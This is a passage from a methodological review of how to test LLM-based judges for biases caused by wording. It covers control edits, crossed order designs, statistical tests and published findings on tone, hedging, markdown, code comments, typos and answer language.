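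When a model checks the edited answers, the question it is asked matters. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For cues such as tone and formatting, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove the cue from the better answer and add it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each new pair, and the researchers dropped the pair if the model's verdict differed from the original human preference. This left between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs for each cue.

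Some of the dropped pairs probably had faulty rewrites. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a judge and may share the biases under test. If a confident tone led it to choose the worse answer, the pair was dropped, even though such pairs reveal the bias. Chen and colleagues asked only whether two versions state the same facts, which carries less of this risk.

People should check at least a sample of the rewrites. In CALM, five students with experience in language processing checked rewrites for the intended cue and for unintended changes, deciding by majority vote. For each type they checked, they found the cue in at least 98% of the rewrites and no unintended changes in 90% to 97%.

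A few faulty rewrites matter less when the effect is large. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, GPT-4o changed its verdict on 75.7% of the pairs. The students found unintended changes in only 3.2% of those rewrites, so faulty rewrites can't explain the result. In the test of longer answers, 7.2% of the rewrites had unintended changes and GPT-4o changed only 2.3% of its verdicts, so faulty rewrites could account for all of the changed verdicts.

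The evaluator should remove faulty rewrites before seeing any verdicts, because someone who knows the verdicts may be tempted to look for faults only in the pairs with unwelcome results.

### Three controls

A neutral control edit is about as large as the cue but should not affect the verdict. If the cue is the opening "Happy to help", the control could be "Here is why", which also has three words and goes in the same place. If the friendly opening changes 9% of the verdicts and the neutral one changes 7%, most of the effect comes from adding any opening. When a language model adds the cue by rewriting the answer, it should also write a paraphrase without the cue, since any rewrite by that model may be smoother than the original.

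Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, show how much a neutral control can change the interpretation of a result. They had eleven language models make decisions about 3,000 short case descriptions, such as whether to interview an applicant, rather than judge answers. They then swapped a detail that should not matter. In 300 control pairs, which differed only in punctuation or one synonym, about 5% of the decisions changed. Swapping a prestigious source for a modest one changed 5.8% on average, and swapping names or other signs of identity changed 2.2%. Neither average is clearly above the control. For investment decisions, however, swapping the source changed 22.6%.

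The 5% is an average over models, so each judge needs its own baseline. The three steadiest models changed only 1.1% to 1.3% of their decisions, even after the swaps meant to reveal bias.

Random word changes are the second control. For each case, Basu and Chakraborty's method makes 20 versions by replacing random words in the same part of the text, changing as many tokens as the real swap does. The win rate is the share of cases in which the real swap changed the decision more often than the random versions did on average. A win rate above 55% is supposed to show a systematic effect.

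This threshold can't work as defined. A case whose decision did not change after the real swap can't count as a win, so the win rate can't be higher than the flip rate. Even the 22.6% flip rate for investment decisions would be far too low to pass, and the paper reports no win rates. The evaluator can still use the 20 random versions in a permutation test within items, shuffling the cue's label among all 21 changed versions. In a constructed example with 200 items, the cue changes 36 verdicts and a random version changes 12 on average, so the excess is 12 percentage points.

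Swapping in random words can also ruin an answer. "Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of windows" is nonsense, and a judge should reject it. Such a control sets the baseline too high and can hide a real bias, whereas swapping in a single synonym may set it too low. Using both controls gives a range for the baseline.

The third control is to have people who don't know the purpose of the test compare the same pairs under the same instruction. If raters told to consider only accuracy still prefer the plain versions in 70 of 100 pairs, either the rewrites have damaged the content or the raters share the judge's bias, and the evaluator should inspect the texts again. If the raters split evenly and the judge prefers the plain version 80 times, the rewrites are a less likely explanation. CALM lacks this control because the students who checked its rewrites did not compare the answers.

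Another model can't replace the human raters. Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits should change a verdict, because with labels from a model, the test would only have shown whether two models agree.

### Why the cue must go on both answers

In a constructed example, a judge biased against angry phrasing compares 100 pairs in which the better answer is known, and gets 80 right. When the better answer is reworded to sound angry, 30 of the correct verdicts become wrong, and accuracy falls to 50%. When the worse answer is reworded instead, 10 of the 20 wrong verdicts become right, and accuracy rises to 90%. An evaluator who tried only the second version would find that the judge kept 90% of its verdicts and became more accurate.

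CALM's results for GPT-4o show how an average can hide a strong bias. GPT-4o compared two correct answers to maths and science questions, one better written than the other. It kept its verdict on 98.7% of the pairs when the worse answer had an angry tone, but on only 24.3% when the better answer did. When the same prompt was repeated, it kept 99.8% of its verdicts. The benchmark's main results give GPT-4o 69.9% for emotional tone, averaged over four emotions and both placements. A reader could infer from that average that GPT-4o was moderately sensitive to tone in general, but it was strongly biased against some tones.

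Testing both placements also separates a preference from confusion:

| Effect of the cue on the judge | Accuracy with the cue on the better answer | Accuracy with the cue on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge punishes it | Falls | Rises |
| The judge rewards it | Rises | Falls |
| It makes the judge less reliable | Falls | Falls |

To test for length bias, CALM used GPT-4-Turbo to lengthen only the worse answers. GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its verdicts, which is evidence against a strong preference for long answers. But a bias against long answers would have produced the same result.

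### Flips toward and away from the right answer

JudgeBiasBench also uses a single placement for each cue. It always puts cues such as tone and formatting on the worse answer, and statements of the author's gender or race on the better one. Its main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. Excluding verdicts that were already wrong keeps errors the judge made without the cue from counting as bias. But the rate includes random flips, and it can't detect a bias against a tone or format, because putting such a cue on the worse answer would only turn wrong verdicts into right ones.

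Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the flips in both directions and compare them with McNemar's test. Chance should produce as many flips from correct to wrong as from wrong to correct, even for a very accurate judge. In the table, the net loss is the difference between the two counts as a share of all pairs:

| Judge | Bias sensitivity rate | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net loss of accuracy | p-value |
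|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points | below 0.001 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 points | 0.056 |

The third judge is a reward model, which gives each answer a score and writes no text. Flips in the other direction almost cancel its sensitivity rate of 11.4%, so that rate alone is not clear evidence of bias. For Claude, too, the sensitivity rate is about five times the net loss. Some of the flips from wrong to correct may come from the filter, which kept only pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro got right after the rewrite, whether or not it had got the originals right. The true losses could therefore be larger.

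These counts combine all the cues that apply to a judge, including position for the first two judges and signs of gender and race for all three. To find which cue caused the loss, an evaluator needs both counts for each cue separately.

Accuracy on unchanged answers does not predict a model's bias sensitivity rate or how its flips split. Another reward model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, was right on 83.1% of the original pairs, almost the same as Skywork's 83.0%. Its bias sensitivity rate was 23.3%, and its flips split 588 to 161.

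### Crossing the rewrite with the order

CALM always shows the better answer first, so when that answer is written in an angry tone, the effects of tone and position are mixed together. Soumik had a similar problem because his answers with markdown formatting always came before the plain ones, so he ran the 50 pairs again in the opposite order and averaged the results.

In a crossed design, every version appears in both positions. The simplest form compares the plain and the cued version of the same answer. This constructed example has 150 such pairs and no ties:

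| | Cued version second: cued wins | Cued version second: plain wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Cued version first: cued wins** | 81 (cued both times) | 24 (first place both times) |
| **Cued version first: plain wins** | 12 (second place both times) | 33 (plain both times) |

The table supports two paired sign tests, one for position bias and one for the cue. The position test excluded pairs with the same winner in both orders, but the cue test uses only those pairs. If the judge had no preference for either version, the cued one would be as likely to win twice as the plain one. The cued version won twice in 81 pairs and the plain version in 33, which gives a p-value below 0.0001, so the judge favors the cue. The net lean is (81 − 33) / 150 = 32 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 45.

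The evidence about position bias comes from the 36 pairs in which the winner changed with the order. The judge chose the first answer in 24 of these pairs and the second in 12 (p ≈ 0.065). This doesn't prove a position bias, but the evaluator can't rule one out either, because the interval for the net lean of 8 points toward first place runs from roughly 0 to 16.

If the evaluator had shown each pair only once, with the cued version first, the cued version would have won 105 of 150 comparisons, or 70%. With the cued version second, it would have won 93, or 62%. The evaluator could not tell from either figure alone how much of it was due to position.

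Comparing two versions of the same answer is a sensitive test because only the phrasing differs, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to the harm. A judge may prefer the friendly version when the texts are otherwise identical, yet ignore friendliness when one answer is right and the other wrong. To estimate the effect on real verdicts, the evaluator has to compare each version with a different answer to the same question. The comparison is run with no cue, with the cue on the better answer and with the cue on the worse answer, each in both orders, which takes six requests per question. A neutral control on each answer adds four more, so 150 questions need 1,500 requests.

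### When the judge gives scores

For a judge that scores one answer at a time, there is no order to cross. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge by the condition

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where s is the score, x the original input, T a rewrite that preserves the content, and E the average over the judge's random variation. The evaluator scores both versions of every answer and analyzes the differences. In this constructed example, the scale runs from 1 to 100:

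| Answer | Plain | Cued | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 75 | −7 | 6 |
| 2 | 64 | 66 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 79 | −12 | 8 |
| 4 | 73 | 69 | −4 | 4 |
| 5 | 58 | 59 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 77 | 68 | −9 | 7 |
| 7 | 85 | 82 | −3 | 3 |
| 8 | 70 | 64 | −6 | 5 |

The average difference is −4.75 points. A sign test on the six decreases and two increases gives p ≈ 0.29, but it doesn't account for both increases being tiny.

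The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the increases, here 1 + 2 = 3. If the cue had no effect, each rank would be equally likely to belong to an increase or a decrease, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of increases and decreases would be equally likely. In five of them the ranks of the increases add up to 3 or less, and another five are equally extreme in the other direction, so p = 10/256 ≈ 0.04.

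Many judges use a scale of only 1 to 5, so most score differences between the two versions of an answer are zero. The usual form of the signed-rank test drops the zeros, which is acceptable for the p-value, but the average difference should include them. Otherwise, a cue that affects one answer in ten will appear to affect all of them. Averaging several runs for each version reduces both the number of zeros and the noise.

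Scores can reveal a shift that is too small to change many verdicts. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the average score gap between the better and the worse answer shrank for all seven reward models after the cues were added. For the Skywork model in the table, it fell from 9.15 to 8.54, although the results on verdict flips were inconclusive. The study reports no statistical test for this drop.

### Testing several cues

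An evaluator who tests 20 harmless cues at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the biases reported. To keep it at 5% with m tests, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/m. Here is a constructed example with five cues:

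| Rank | Cue | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headings | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Apology | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Slang | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Exclamation marks | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Formal wording | 0.200 | 0.05 |

The evaluator looks for the lowest row in which the p-value is within its threshold, which here is slang. Slang and every cue above it count as biases, including the apology, even though its p-value is above its own threshold. Without a correction, four cues would have counted as biases. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01, would have left only headings.

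No correction can make up for small samples. Basu and Chakraborty applied the procedure to 330 tests, one for each combination of model, field and type of swap, but each test in the main experiment had only about ten cases. With a baseline of 5%, four changed decisions out of ten give p ≈ 0.001, while the threshold at rank 1 is 0.05/330 ≈ 0.00015. If only one combination were biased, it would need five changes out of ten to pass. It would have been better to use the same number of requests to test fewer cues with more items each.

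### How large a bias has to be to matter

It is better to derive the smallest effect of interest from how the judge will be used than to apply the same limit to every test, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* does with its 5-point limit.

Suppose a benchmark compares two models, and the first uses headings in 60% of its answers and the second in 10%. If the two choose their formatting independently, only the first has headings in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of comparisons, and only the second has them in 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. If headings raise an answer's chance of winning by d points, the first model gains

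0.54d − 0.04d = 0.5d.

An evaluator who can accept an error of 1 point in the win rate must therefore set the limit at d = 2 points. If both models used headings equally often, even a strong bias would favor neither of them.

Showing that a bias is smaller than the limit can take many more pairs than finding a large one. If a cue changes 10% of the verdicts, equally often in each direction, 300 pairs give a confidence interval of about 3.6 points either way, which is too wide for a limit of 2 points. For an 80% chance that the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points, the evaluator needs about 2,600 pairs. An evaluator with only 300 should plan to report that the result is unclear, not that the judge is unbiased.

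Before sending the first request, the evaluator should write down this limit, the list of cues, the main test for each cue, how ties will be treated and the rules for excluding rewrites. If the results suggest a new cue or subgroup, the evaluator can test it on a fresh set of items.

### Why the judge's explanation is not enough

A much easier method would be to look for mentions of tone or formatting in the judge's explanations. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether this works. They gave six judges pairs of answers, each followed by an invented label, such as a note dating the answer to 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the answers. The judges had to name the better answer and briefly explain why.

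There were 100 pairs from each of two sources, ELI5 (simple explanations of factual topics) and LitBench (creative writing). The shift in the table is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the first response after the labels were swapped:

| Judge | Label | Source | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | ELI5 | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | LitBench | 71 | 0% |
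| Qwen3-235B | Date | ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | LitBench | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | ELI5 | 3 | 46% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku clearly favored the newer date and never mentioned it. Qwen mentioned ethnicity in almost half of its explanations, but the label hardly affected which response it chose overall. A search of the explanations would have missed the two strong biases and flagged the weak one. Qwen's shift for dates was about the same on both sources, but the mentions almost disappeared on LitBench.

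The judges were asked to give the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have affected the verdict. A judge that reasons first might mention more of what influences it. The cues were also labels rather than changes in wording, and a judge may be more likely to criticize an angry tone than to mention that it relied on a date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did criticize the angry dictionary answer.

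Even an explanation that seems to mention the cue can be hard to interpret. In an example from CALM, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to an answer about global poverty after the researchers added a fake web address to it, and praised the answer for its World Bank statistics. Ye and colleagues interpret this as an appeal to the fake reference, but the answer already contained the statistics when the judge preferred the other one. An evaluator can use explanations to choose which cue to test next, but still has to change the cue and see whether the verdict changes.

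## Which phrasings judges favour or punish

Some wording changes affect judges much more than others do, and the same change can help an answer in one test and hurt it in another. Few studies of these effects meet every design rule from the previous section, so each result needs to be checked for causes other than the wording change.

### Hedged and confident answers

Writers use hedges such as "I think" or "probably" to show how sure they are. Many developers want their models to hedge when unsure, and a judge that punishes hedges would discourage this.

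*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark with 2,000 answers to factual questions and 823 pairs of answers to instructions. GPT-4o added common expressions of confidence or doubt to the answers, and people checked and corrected the results. For the factual questions, the judge also saw a reference answer and had to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The table shows how many of GPT-4's answers two of the five judges accepted:

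| Judge | GPT-4's answers | Unchanged | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wrong | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Correct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Wrong | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

Hedging made both judges reject more answers, whether right or wrong, so they were penalising the hedge itself and not just becoming less reliable. Human raters on the same benchmark judged answers by correctness. But some of the hedges are close to refusals. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a weak judge might treat as a refusal. That would also explain why the penalty was so much smaller for the larger model.

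Datta and Baitalik (2026) at first found a similar penalty in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, then traced at least part of it to their own test. Their pilot used five questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given a reference answer and accepted 19 of the 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60%).

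In the errors, they found unnatural or ambiguous sentences, especially in Hindi, that the judge could plausibly have misunderstood. They simplified the templates, added automatic checks for problems such as duplicates and unusual lengths, and expanded the benchmark from five questions to 320. The judge then accepted 1,278 of 1,280 correct assertive answers and 1,279 of 1,280 correct hedged ones. The audit removed the penalty, but because the templates and the number of questions changed together, it's unclear how much each change contributed. Running the repaired templates on the original five questions would separate the two effects.

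A strong preference remained when the judge compared two answers and could choose the more correct one or declare a tie:

| Answers compared | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never let a confident tone outweigh a factual error. But when both answers were correct, it picked a winner by tone, even though the right verdict was a tie.

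Datta and Baitalik don't read this as a universal bias against hedging. They tested one judge on short factual questions, and the prompt included a reference answer, which favours concise answers that resemble it. The second row of the table fits this explanation. When both answers were wrong, so neither matched the reference, the judge declared a tie in 89% of cases. The hedged answers also began with extra words, and the benchmark has no control with a neutral opening of the same length. It would be useful to repeat the comparison without the reference, and on questions where doubt is justified.

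### Informal and non-native writing

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote model answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of each answer, one with grammar mistakes, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal maths solution begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" and reaches the same result as the original.

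Two judges scored all the answers from 1 to 10, under explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. The essays still lost points:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | −0.60 | −0.30 |

In maths and programming, most differences were close to zero. The largest statistically significant one was in maths, where Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing.

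The reported effect size for Llama and informal essays, a Cohen's d of 4.25, is the average drop divided by its standard deviation. The standard deviation was therefore only about 0.45 points, so nearly every informal essay lost around two points, and a few careless rewrites can't have caused the drop.

However, all the rewrites could have lost some of the argument's precision when formal prose was turned into slang. This would affect essays more than equations, because essays depend more on exact wording. The study's human scores can't show whether this happened, because people gave one score per question instead of grading each version. The contrast between subjects is also less clear than it looks, because both judges gave most maths answers nearly full marks in every version, which left little room for a preference to show.

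### First-person narration and grammatical voice

A text can also influence a judge through who appears to be telling the story. Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, used Wikipedia discussions that ended in a personal attack. They replaced one speaker's username with "Me", left everything that the speakers wrote unchanged, and asked four judges three questions. The table shows how often the judges recognized the attack or named the attacker:

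| Question | Attacker has a username | Attacker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the conversation end in a personal attack? | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Who made the attack? | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| Whose behavior was more problematic? | 66.7% | 58.5% |

When the researchers removed the attack and left only the conversation before it, the share of verdicts that blamed the attacker fell from 48.2% to 38.3%. The judges were therefore more lenient toward the narrator, mainly on the question that left more room for opinion.

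However, "Me" was also one of the possible replies, and the judges may have avoided it because the others were all usernames. When a speaker other than the attacker was labeled "Me", the judges got better at identifying the attacker, by 16.2 points in conversations between two people but hardly at all in those with six or more. This suggests that avoidance matters, because a judge that rules out "Me" in a two-person conversation has only the attacker left to choose. Replacing "Me" with a neutral label such as "Editor" would help show whether judges side with the narrator or avoid a reply that looks out of place.

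The experiment changed a label, so it doesn't show how judges treat answers written in the first person. No study cited in this section compares active with passive voice in otherwise identical answers. An evaluator could test this by having a judge compare "Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch" with "The recrystallisation of starch is sped up by cold". The passive version has to keep "by cold", because otherwise it wouldn't name the cause.

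### Emotional tone

Newer judges have largely lost their position bias on ordinary questions, but tone still affects their judgments. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested judges with CALM's cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites, which affected judges from 2026 at least as much as those from 2024. Tone was also the strongest bias in the typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. A typical one chose the better answer 99% of the time originally, but only 42% of the time after that answer was rewritten in an emotional tone.

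The typed decision models' own probabilities gave little warning of this drop, because tone reversed even confident verdicts.

How much of this is bias depends on how the rewrites changed the answers. The better answer is better only because it is clearer, and an outburst in the middle of an explanation can remove that advantage. If it does, a different verdict is reasonable, even if every fact is still there. An accuracy of 42% is also not far from the 50% we would expect from a judge that no longer distinguishes between the answers.

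Among the judges that write text, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether tone changed a verdict. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which also suggests that the rewrites differ in more than the strength of the emotion. Some of the original pairs may also just have been hard to judge.

Lost clarity probably doesn't explain the whole effect. When the better answer sounded angry, GPT-4o usually switched to the other one, even though that answer had been the less clear of the two. Measuring how much of the effect comes from tone would require comparing the same pairs for clarity alone.

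### Length, citations and markdown

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. He measured each judge's preference as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The two negative scores reflect net differences of two and six pairs, which could easily be chance. In the pairs where one answer had been cut short, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

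*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five judges from 2026 punished it when it was added to the better answer. They were told to ignore length, but padding can also make an answer less clear.

Invented citations had a similar effect on the typed decision models. The typical model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41% when the better answer had a fake citation, and rose to 81% when the worse answer had one. CALM had described judges as giving citations too much credit, but these models counted them against an answer. Some of the citations were implausible, so the penalty may have been justified. A test with real sources would show whether the models penalise those too.

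Layout produced the largest effects in Soumik's study. He compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. On a scale where +1 means that the judge always chose markdown and −1 that it always chose plain prose, the averages over both orders were:

| Judge | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
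| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

The basic prompt asked for the better answer without telling the judge to ignore formatting, so one could defend these verdicts on the grounds that headings and lists make a text easier to use. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. GPT-4o chose it in 53%, close to the human figure.

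The human sample is small. Treating the average as 30 independent choices gives a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 75%. A judge that chose markdown 73% of the time may therefore not differ from people, but one that chose it 97% of the time almost certainly does.

Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the preference but didn't remove it. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60.

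### Names and comments in code

Computer code allows a stricter test than prose, because renaming a program's variables doesn't change what it does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong solution per problem. The judges had to decide, without running the code, whether each program solved its problem.

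The researchers then changed the programs in six ways that don't affect what they do. The table shows four of these changes for Python, with the share of programs that each judge accepted as correct:

| Change | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: wrong programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash: wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 84.3% | 48.2% |
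| An unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| The comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 68.8% | 23.5% |

Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect. In Java, they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs by 26.7 points. Most of this effect doesn't show up in overall accuracy. In Python, GPT-4o's average accuracy over correct and wrong programs fell only from 73.9% to 71.5%, because it rejected more correct programs but also caught more wrong ones.

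Some of these changes are more than superficial. A false comment is a real fault in the code, although it doesn't stop the program from working. Renaming variables is a cleaner test. Surprisingly, meaningless names made both judges more willing to accept Python programs. Moon and colleagues suggest that unusual names may look sophisticated. But meaningless names also make mistakes harder to find, and a judge may accept any program in which it can't find one. That would explain why both judges accepted many more wrong programs but only a few more correct ones.

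The unused function made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini more lenient, so an evaluator can't assume that the same clutter will bias every judge in the same direction. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving their verdict didn't eliminate the biases.

### Typing errors

Typing errors might be expected to make a judge more cautious, but they can do the opposite. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, used short texts about two people and a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. The judge had to decide whether the text pointed to one of them or to neither. The researchers then misspelled a little over a quarter of the words in 3,822 texts and counted the verdicts that changed:

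| Judge | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama initially gave about 2,100 neutral verdicts and 1,700 that named a person, so it had similar numbers of verdicts that could change in each direction. The split for GPT-5.4 is consistent with chance (p ≈ 0.50).

The 3,822 texts come from only 42 questions with different names filled in, so Ryu and colleagues also counted by question, combining typing errors with informal spelling and missing punctuation. Llama changed its answer more often toward naming a person than away from it in 41 of the 42 questions, and the other was a tie. Qwen did so in 39 questions, with one in the opposite direction and two ties. For Gemma the split was 14 to 6, which is not significant.

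Their explanation is that a judge has to understand the whole text to conclude that it favors neither person, while a single readable fragment can suggest that it favors one of them. But the errors also damaged the names, turning "Debra Reeves" into "Derba Reevea". A weak judge may have focused on matching the damaged name to one of the options and then chosen that person. Nobody checked whether people still understood the damaged texts in the same way, so some of the changed verdicts may reflect a real loss of meaning.

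### The language of the answer

When a judge compares an English answer with one in another language, it usually favours the English one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Each judge was told to ignore the language and choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language.

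The researchers measured the preference as

accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right.

Understanding English better wouldn't necessarily make a judge lean toward English answers, because it would help the judge both recognize right ones and reject wrong ones. When the question was in English, the judges leaned toward English answers in most cases. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B almost always leaned toward English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always leaned toward the other language.

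Scores for single answers show the opposite pattern. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used human translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Four judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored them on their own scales. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. The gap on the five-point scale was about 0.4 to 0.5 points. The reward models tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81).

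A judge can favour answers in one language over another even if it usually ranks two answers in the same language correctly. On a set of safety questions, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly. But with the same pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A harmful answer that fails in English could therefore pass in Ukrainian.

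The judges that gave scores from 1 to 5 also received their instructions in the language of the answer, so the translated instructions may have caused part of the shift. They can't be the whole cause, because the reward models received no instructions and had the same tendency.

The two studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. In one, the judge chooses between an English answer and a foreign-language one. In the other, it scores each answer alone, with the whole prompt in one language, and may be more lenient in languages it handles less well. The studies also used different questions and mostly different judges. To compare the two formats directly, the same judge would have to score each answer alone and then choose between the English and translated versions. Until someone does this, an evaluator can't use a bias measured from single scores to correct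 pairwise verdicts, because the correction might go in the wrong direction.

### Familiar text, training data or clarity

One proposed explanation for several of these preferences is that judges favor text that they find easy to predict. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. If a text has T tokens and the model gives each one a probability pᵢ based on the text before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pᵢ).

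Earlier research attributed judges' preference for their own answers to low perplexity, because a model's own text is predictable to it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8, while four tokens with probabilities of 0.1 each have a perplexity of 10.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether it also explains the preference for English:

1. They had the judge answer each question freely.
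2. GPT-4.1 put the right and the wrong answer into the style of that reply, so that an unfamiliar style wouldn't raise the perplexity.
3. They calculated the judge's perplexity for the words that carry the answer.
4. They compared the difference in perplexity between the two answers with the strength of the judge's preference.

The judge tended to prefer the answer with the lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding the languages to the statistical model improved its predictions a lot for Yoruba but only a little for Chinese. Some of this improvement may come from errors in measuring perplexity, which would make perplexity look less important than it is.

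The scores for single answers are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that answers tended to score higher when the model was less certain of the text, which is the opposite of what a preference for predictable text would produce. The results for code don't fit well either, because a string of 24 random letters made judges more likely to accept a program, though it is surely harder to predict than an ordinary variable name. Low perplexity may contribute to some preferences, such as the one for English in direct comparisons, but it can't explain all of them.

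Jadhav and colleagues suggest a different cause. Language models learn mostly from formal writing, and the informal text they see often comes from lower-quality sources, such as casual forum posts. A model could therefore learn to associate slang with poor content. Farzi and colleagues make a similar suggestion about first-person stories. When people ask online whether they were in the wrong, readers blame the narrator less often than the other people involved.

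Both ideas are plausible, but developers rarely publish their training data, and almost any preference can be attributed to that data after the fact. If judges had favored slang, one could have pointed to the many popular and helpful forum posts. A real test would be to train two copies of the same judge on data that differ only in how often informal writing receives good ratings, then compare their verdicts.

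The simplest explanation is that some phrasings really are clearer, and this probably accounts for part of the effects of emotional tone, typing errors and meaningless variable names. The repaired Hindi templates show how large such an effect can be. Clarity can't explain why the word "Me" protects an attacker, since the conversation stays the same. It also explains little of the preference for confident answers, because GPT-4o-mini judged almost all the hedged ones correct when it saw them alone.

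Whatever the cause, wording seems to matter most when the judge has little else to judge by. Confident wording swayed GPT-4o-mini between two correct answers but almost never led it to choose a wrong one. Register mattered in essays but hardly at all in maths. The same seems true of code, even though a program either works or doesn't. GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the wrong Python programs before anyone changed them, so it often couldn't tell that a program was wrong, and a comment was then enough to sway it. As with position bias, an evaluator should test wording on answers that the judge finds hard to tell apart, because a test on easy pairs can miss the effect.

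## When the instruction to the judge is reworded

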